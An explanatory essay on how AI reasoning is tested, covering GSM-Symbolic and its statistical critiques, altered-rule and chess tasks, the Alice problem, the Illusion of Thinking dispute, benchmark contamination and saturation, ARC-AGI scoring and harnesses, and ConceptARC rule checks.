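Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube (14). The template varies Sophie's name, the relative and all the numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 25 models.

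| Model | Original problems | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

GPT-4o scored 95.0 percent on the original questions and 94.9 percent with both changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between the 50 versions of the test. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst scores were about 15 points apart. The researchers proposed that language models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason formally. The results with new names do not fit the simplest form of this idea, because a model that had memorised the exact wording should have scored lower than these models did.

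ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) argues that the variation between versions is what chance would produce. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems will have scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

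The new numbers were also larger. In Sophie's template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem. Small models make more mistakes when adding larger numbers. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers, but 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. If other templates have the same flaw, it could account for much of Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference was under one point.

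Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. They modelled the odds of a correct answer as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a + bV + cG + u_t,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a rewritten problem and 0 for an original, $u_t$ reflects the difficulty of template $t$, and $G$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem. For Sophie's original problem, $G$ is 5.1. With 50 of each kind of toy and a total of 300, it is 7.6. The coefficient $b$ measures the effect of rewriting after allowing for larger numbers.

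Without adjusting for larger numbers, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and the adjustment removed the significance for four of them. For five of the eight, the change was also no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues asked for answers in any of four other formats, such as a short Python program. These results weaken the claim that language models in general cannot reason. But they don't show that rewriting had no effect, because a real drop of a few points can easily go undetected with only 100 original problems.

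In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding an irrelevant clause to maths problems made models less accurate. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. Most models improved little when they were shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

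Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 945 problems, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged irrelevant. For example, it rejected a remark that the items had cost €12 each last month, since a reader might wonder which price to use, but kept a remark that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

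GPT-4o is the most informative case because the new study used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why GPT-4o's drop disappeared. However, GPT-5.5 chose which problems to keep. If language models tend to mistake a certain kind of clause for a relevant one, GPT-5.5 may have labelled those clauses ambiguous and removed the problems that would have exposed the weakness. Ambiguity does not excuse every mistake, since most people would probably count a small kiwi as a kiwi. A fairer filter would keep problems whose extra clause most people would ignore.

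### Altered rules and unfamiliar positions

Another way to test whether a model has learned a method or memorised answers is to change the rules of a familiar task. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this for eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where nine is written as 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. GPT-4, the best model at the time, was almost perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9.

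The prompt stated the new rule, so the model did not have to guess it. Wu and colleagues also checked that models understood the rule by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes next in the new base. GPT-4 may still have had a general method for addition, since people who can add in any base are also slower and less reliable in an unfamiliar one. Other researchers have tested models on letter-string analogies with a reordered alphabet, where the main dispute is how to compare models fairly with people.

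In chess, researchers can keep the rules fixed and vary only how familiar the position is. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) prepared three sets of 500 positions. Positions in the most familiar set each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. For the second set, the researchers played ten random moves on each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the least familiar set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

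Each model was given each position as a line of text and asked for the best move. A chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). The maximum loss was 1,000 centipawns, which was also the score for an illegal move. The table gives results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss, Gemini | Average loss, Claude |
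|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% | 14 | 35 |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% | 207 | 434 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% | 729 | 830 |

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules for moving pieces are the same in every position. A system that had fully learned those rules should not break them more often in unfamiliar positions. But the rules may be harder to apply in those positions, because a player in check has few legal moves and placing pieces at random may produce checks more often than standard openings do. In one example, GPT-5 made an illegal move by ignoring a check.

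Claude's figure for the random positions also depends on a limit on answer length. Claude reached the limit in 200 of the 500 positions, usually because it began to reason at length when the instructions asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Without the cut-off answers, its share of illegal moves is 54.3 percent, close to Gemini's.

With more reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 846 centipawns to 299 in the random positions, and from about 51 to 12 in the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the ratio between the two losses grew from 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. However, the difference between them shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. Lc0, a specialised chess network that learned by playing itself, also lost about 14 times as much on its worst set as on its best, although it never made an illegal move.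 Much of the ratio may therefore come from the difficulty of the positions. Nobody has yet tested people on the same positions.

### Small variations of one problem

Long tests can hide large differences in how well a model answers nearly identical questions. Suppose Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave language models four versions of this "Alice in Wonderland" problem, changing only the two numbers and keeping both at 7 or below. They asked each model each version at least 30 times.

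Most models from 2024 gave the right answer less than 40 percent of the time. GPT-4o averaged 59 percent, Claude 3 Opus 51 and GPT-4 48. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another. Larger numbers might explain such variation in *GSM-Symbolic*, but they cannot here because all the numbers were small.

Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer and needs the same addition. The models did well on these questions, and most of the swings disappeared, so they could read the numbers, add them and recognise that Alice is a girl. They did not reliably work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

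Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem was published, did well on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but badly on a version that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination, and showed that it could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model's accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100 percent on most versions, but it still did badly on the one with both names. However, a month is a short time for a published problem to influence a new model, so Claude's results may have had another cause.

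For reasoning models, the researchers used newer problems instead of the published ones. In the simplest, male and female friends replace the brothers and sisters. The table compares accuracy on these problems with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of advanced school maths problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
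| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, but most models' scores still varied widely between versions of a question. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were exceptions, scoring above 70 percent with little variation. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that those two had been trained on similar problems.

These results show that a high score on hard problems does not guarantee success on an easy one. They don't show how often models fail on easy problems in general, because each problem had at most six versions, and running the same version thirty times doesn't add variety. Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as the main limitation. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), such mistakes seem to be getting harder to find in newer models, and on SimpleBench, a test built around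 them, models have come close to the average human score. But GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one misleading GSM8K question wrong, as people do too, and some models suggested walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned.

### Longer and less certain problems

A test can also keep the rule and make the problem bigger. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) does this with I-RAVEN, the corrected set of Raven's matrices. It describes the puzzles in text, lengthens each row from 3 panels to 10 and raises the number of possible values for an attribute, such as size, from 10 to as many as 1,000.

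On attributes that follow an arithmetic rule, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.6 percent on the ordinary puzzles to 8.4 percent on the largest, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 74.8 to 65.8 percent. GPT-4 still chose the right answer to 76.6 percent of the large puzzles, presumably because arithmetic rules govern only some of the attributes. Its overall score therefore did not show that it failed almost completely on arithmetic rules.

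Camposampiero and colleagues then simulated imperfect vision by adding as many as ten irrelevant attributes with random values and by replacing exact values with probabilities, so that the correct value might get a probability of only 0.51. The irrelevant attributes alone lowered R1's overall accuracy from 82.8 percent to 77.0, and the probabilities alone lowered it to 63.0. With both changes, R1 fell to about 23 percent and o3-mini to 17, where guessing would give 12.5. Both models still predicted the arithmetic attributes almost as well as with one change alone, so arithmetic was not the main cause of the drop. The researchers could not tell whether the main cause was the length of the prompts or difficulty with probabilities.

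The best-known dispute in this field also concerned longer problems. In June 2025, Apple researchers, including several from the *GSM-Symbolic* team, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023.

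The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. The Apple team concluded that the models could not apply a general method reliably.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper written with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that the answers to the largest Hanoi puzzles were longer than the models' output limit, and that models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space. Another puzzle, about getting people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had counted failures on these impossible versions as errors. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the Hanoi moves,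 models wrote one that worked for 15 disks. Textbooks often include such a program, so this is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem.

Occasional errors could also cause a collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks perfectly is $p^{\,2^n-1}$. With $p=0.999$, the chance is 88 percent for 7 disks, 36 percent for 10 and less than 2 percent for 12, although the model follows the same rule throughout. This is why Nezhurina and colleagues prefer short problems of fixed difficulty, where a failure is easier to interpret.

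A later study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reran both puzzles to try to settle the matter. When the river puzzles were all solvable, models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves in small batches. The objection about impossible puzzles was therefore correct, but output limits do not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures.

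### Renewed questions and saturated tests

Once researchers publish a rewritten question, developers can train models on it too. Some benchmarks therefore keep adding questions. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming problems from contests and records the date of each, so that an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ended. One family of DeepSeek models did much worse on problems published after its release than on older ones. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as maths competitions and news articles.

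A recent question is unlikely to be in the training data, but it may still closely resemble older ones. Contests also vary in difficulty, so a drop in a model's scores after a certain date is only convincing if other models show no drop at that point. Researchers can also keep the questions private. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k at first, promising to publish it by June 2025, and the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks also have private sets. But to test a commercial model, researchers usually have to send the questions to the company that runs it, so Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

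Other tests become less useful through saturation, when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in May 2026 that this had happened to most reasoning tests that use text questions which are easy to mark and take an expert a few hours at most. It recommends giving up at least one of these features, or setting problems that no person has solved. Its staff photographed the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models were right only about 40 percent of the time.

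A saturated test can still show that models are robust to the changes it covers. The leading models now reliably handle new names and numbers in school maths problems. The evidence on unfamiliar chess positions is less favourable, but it comes mostly from models run at their lowest reasoning settings. None of the studies in this section includes a model from the second half of 2026, so they cannot show how large the remaining gaps are now.

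Faulty marking can distort a test as well. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model passes each one if its code changes satisfy automatic checks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, but the two can also interact. If a check accepts only the original programmer's version of a solution, a model that remembers that version will pass, while one that solves the problem in its own way may fail.

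## Puzzles and games that no system has seen

A newly written question can still closely resemble thousands of older ones. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to avoid this by giving every puzzle its own rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions.

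### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. In the small invented example below, slashes separate the rows, and black is 0, blue is 1 and red is 2.

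| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 11000 / 11001 / 00001 | 22000 / 22001 / 00001 |
| Example 2 | 10000 / 10111 / 00000 | 10000 / 10222 / 00000 |
| Example 3 | 00001 / 11001 / 00001 | 00002 / 11002 / 00002 |
| Test | 10011 / 10011 / 10000 | ? |

In the first example, a square of four blue cells turns red and a column of two stays blue. At least four rules fit: recolour the leftmost shape, the square one, the widest one, or the one with the most cells. The second example eliminates "leftmost" and "square", because a row of three turns red and the column to its left stays blue. The third eliminates "widest", because a column of three turns red and a wider row of two stays blue. "Most cells" fits all three examples and gives 10022 / 10022 / 10000 for the test. A solver gets two attempts, and one of them must be right in every cell (*ARCANA*, 2026).

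To solve this puzzle, a person has to see touching cells as one object and compare the sizes of objects. The designers call these basic ideas core knowledge, a term from research on young children. Core knowledge also covers symmetry, the difference between inside and outside, and, in the games, simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers want everyone to start with the same knowledge, which is the "priors" term in Chollet's measure.

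ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex; some puzzles, for instance, require applying several in sequence. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles and 120 public evaluation puzzles, according to the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI*. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on another 120 semi-private puzzles, which could leak because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It uses a further private set only in its annual competition, where entrants submit programs that run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

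| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% |
| 2024 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

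The o3 result cost roughly $20 a puzzle by Chollet's first estimate, and o3 reached 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. NVARC's entry cost 20 cents a puzzle. The Poetiq figure comes from IntuitionLabs, which adds that no system on the public leaderboards had passed 5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent target in the results of 4 December 2026. They had to work offline and on a small budget, so cheap systems can now solve these puzzles as well as expensive ones.

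### How the winning systems work

The 2020 winner used program search. Its programmer wrote a library of simple operations, such as "find the shapes", "pick the largest" and "colour it red", and the computer tried combinations until one turned every example input into the right output. With 100 operations there are 100 million ways to chain four of them, so a good method of guiding the search helps a lot. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a recent system with no neural network that looks for the program that best compresses the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each.

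Language models can also propose the programs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists an earlier system that used Grok-4 to write and improve rules in plain English instead of computer code. That system scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

Test-time training produced the jump of 2024. After receiving the test puzzles, the system adjusts a neural network's weights using the examples they contain. In the puzzle above, it could hide the third output, train the network to produce it from the other examples, and repeat this with rotated or recoloured copies. NVARC combined this method with generated practice puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a network from scratch for an hour and a half on public puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles. It scored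 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to improve it. A first program for the puzzle above might recolour the leftmost shape. This works on the first example but fails on the second, so the system tries recolouring the widest shape. That fails on the third, so it tries the shape with the most cells. The loop works because the system can check a program against the examples without knowing the test answer. It can still fail if a wrong rule fits all the examples.

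One of the top entries of 2026, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), combined several of these ideas. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four graphics cards. Several copies separately write and test programs for each puzzle, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none of which was decisive alone.

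### Training on look-alike puzzles

By early 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had come to doubt that high scores on grid puzzles showed an ability to adapt. It suspected that models had trained on millions of generated puzzles similar to the benchmark's. If so, almost every private puzzle would closely resemble one in the training data, and the model would have little left to work out. Keeping the private puzzles secret does not prevent this if they come from the same distribution as the public ones.

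The foundation's evidence was that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without being told it. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of similar puzzles. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from web pages about them.

It is also unclear how much such training would help a model. NVARC openly trained on generated puzzles and scored only 24 percent, although its model was tiny compared with Gemini and ran on a small budget. The foundation concluded that future private sets should differ from everything its designers have published, and it built ARC-AGI-3 that way.

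### Games without instructions

In the public game ls20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Players aren't told these rules, so they have to press keys and see what happens. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that assumed it could reuse the stations, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy.

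All the games appear on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo action and a click on a chosen cell. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation set up its own studio to make the games and tested 414 candidate games on members of the public. It used 135, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The non-public games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers much more to imitate.

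To check that the games differ from each other, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them and was at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If they found one, they treated the games as too similar. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the lengths of the shortest programs for games A and B, and $L_{AB}$ the length of the shortest program that solves both. The games fail the check if

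$$L_{AB}\le \tfrac12(L_A+L_B).$$

This is a lenient standard. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so $L_{AB}$ is at least the larger of $L_A$ and $L_B$, which is at least half their sum. The games can therefore fail only if the shortest programs for A, for B and for both are all the same length. If A and B each need 100 lines and a joint program needs 120, the games have a great deal in common but still pass. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so in practice the check may reject more games. But it compares games only with each other, and does not measure how much they differ from existing video games or from games that an AI company might generate.

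The designers also checked that levels could not easily be won by luck. They mapped each level as a network of possible states linked by the player's actions, and estimated how often random play would win, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. They then ran a million random steps to confirm that random play won no level after the first. The first level of ls20 has odds of 1 in 355, which they accept because first levels are meant to be easy. A smarter search can still succeed where random play fails. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning entry scored 12.58 percent with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then explored widely.

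### The action-efficiency score

The score penalises that kind of exploration by comparing the AI's number of actions with a person's. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first try. If the AI takes $a$ actions, the level score is

$$s=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The formula in the 20 April 2026 version of the foundation's paper also squares the cap, which would let a level earn up to 132 percent. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both give a maximum of 115 percent, so I have applied the cap after squaring.

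The foundation scores a whole game by averaging its level scores, counting level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. Here is a made-up game with three levels.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | $(h/a)^2$ | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3 |

The game score is $(0.25+2.30+1.69)/6$, or 71 percent. With the squared cap it would be 76 percent. If the AI never finished level 3, it would get 42.5 percent. The game score also cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight, which would be 3/6, or 50 percent, if level 3 were unfinished. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all the games.

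An AI can score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without matching the human baseline on every level, because fast levels can make up for a slow one. In this game, an AI that earned 1.15 on each of the first two levels would need only 0.85 on the third. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, though, describes a score of 100 percent as matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

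### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember. The foundation's Standard harness provides no tools and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. The table gives results from the foundation's own testing in 2026.

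| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no tools | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, no tools | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
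| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that scores depended heavily on memory. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent in one that kept its reasoning and summarised old moves.

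The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while human testers earned roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

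The competition tests offline systems on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. It does not adjust the model's weights on the test games, so it keeps what it learns about a game only in those files and the model's current context.

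### Did the models learn the games or recognise them?

The look-alike argument might apply to the games too, because a company could generate thousands of games in the same format and train its model on them. The foundation warned of this in its paper, and outsiders cannot easily detect it. The timing is consistent with such training. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the games' release scored at most 30 percent in the official harness, and the highest scores came from models released months later. But those later models were also stronger at many other things, which could explain their higher scores.

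This explanation has to account for success on games that share few mechanics with the public ones. Leaked games cannot fully explain that success, because offline systems scored above 70 percent on the fully private set, which is never sent to the AI companies. A player also cannot know in advance what a new marker will do, so even a model that has practised on thousands of games has to find out which rules apply in the one it is playing. However, a heavily trained model might do this by picking from a list of familiar mechanics.

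Someone who thinks the models really learn each game has to explain why the harness matters so much. OpenAI plausibly argues that learning a game takes many moves, and that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game afresh each time. It is harder to explain why Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none". That score would be less surprising if the games were already familiar to the model, although Astra could also have worked things out in the replies it wrote before each action.

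Astra's notes give some direct evidence of learning. Astra developed a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. In a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game. It added combat rules when guards appeared and movement rules when patrols appeared, and it wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

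Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this idea. It has a language model write a program that predicts the result of each action. Schema checks the program against every earlier move, uses it to plan, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, three unmodified models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 percent in the official harness and between 86.1 and 99.2 percent with Schema. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 percent with the full system, 58.8 percent when it described the rules in prose instead of code, and 52.4 percent when it did not stop after failed predictions. Much of the improvement therefore came from what the system did during play. However, Schema's developers could study the public games, so it may do less well on others.

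Games in other formats are a better test. DiG-bench, published in August 2026, presents its games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, so practice on coloured grids would not obviously help. The player has to discover hidden rules before running out of lives. At its highest setting in a plain harness, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games, and with Schema it won all of them. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Astra with Schema collected 33 of the 100 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and averaged more than twice as many actions. MazeBench is less independent, because one of its two designers, Jonathan Pappas, also worked on ARC-AGI-3.

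I think these results make it unlikely that the models simply recognised the games. It seems more likely that they can work out new rules, perhaps because they were trained to do so. Lake and Baroni's small transformer did something similar after training on 100,000 invented languages, and it failed when new cases were too different from its training. Nobody outside the companies knows which games the current models were trained on, so it is hard to say where they would start to fail.

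### What ARC-AGI-4 will add

It took five years for a system to score above 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and about 21 months for the winning competition entry to pass 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after the benchmark's release. The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike most situations outside a game.

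The foundation aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. These tasks will be harder to mark. Designers choose a grid puzzle's single right answer or a game's winning state beforehand, but for an invention task they will need a way to score good solutions that they did not think of themselves.

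## Checking which rule produced the answer

A solver can get a new puzzle right by using a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. ConceptARC, a benchmark that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same kind of coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1 but builds each puzzle around one simple idea, such as "inside" or "above". In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 got it right with a different rule, which was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number from smallest to largest, and return the second, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows below compare the two rules.

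| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Example 2: 1 3 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Test: 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternative test: 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

Both rules pass the first test, and only the alternative test distinguishes them. HANS similarly exposes a known shortcut by using cases where the shortcut fails. But a designer could hardly have anticipated Claude's rule. Researchers can instead ask a model for its rule or examine the model's internal computation.

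### The rules behind ConceptARC answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for both an answer grid and the rule behind it. Each model had one attempt at each of 480 puzzles covering 16 concepts. The grids came either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images, and in some conditions the models could write and run Python programs. The figures below come from the paper's October 2026 revision. The human results come from Moskvichev's original study, in which people saw images. The table gives the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

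| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Claude's score would rise from 60.2 to 72.5 percent if the marking accepted correct grids with formatting errors, such as extra brackets.

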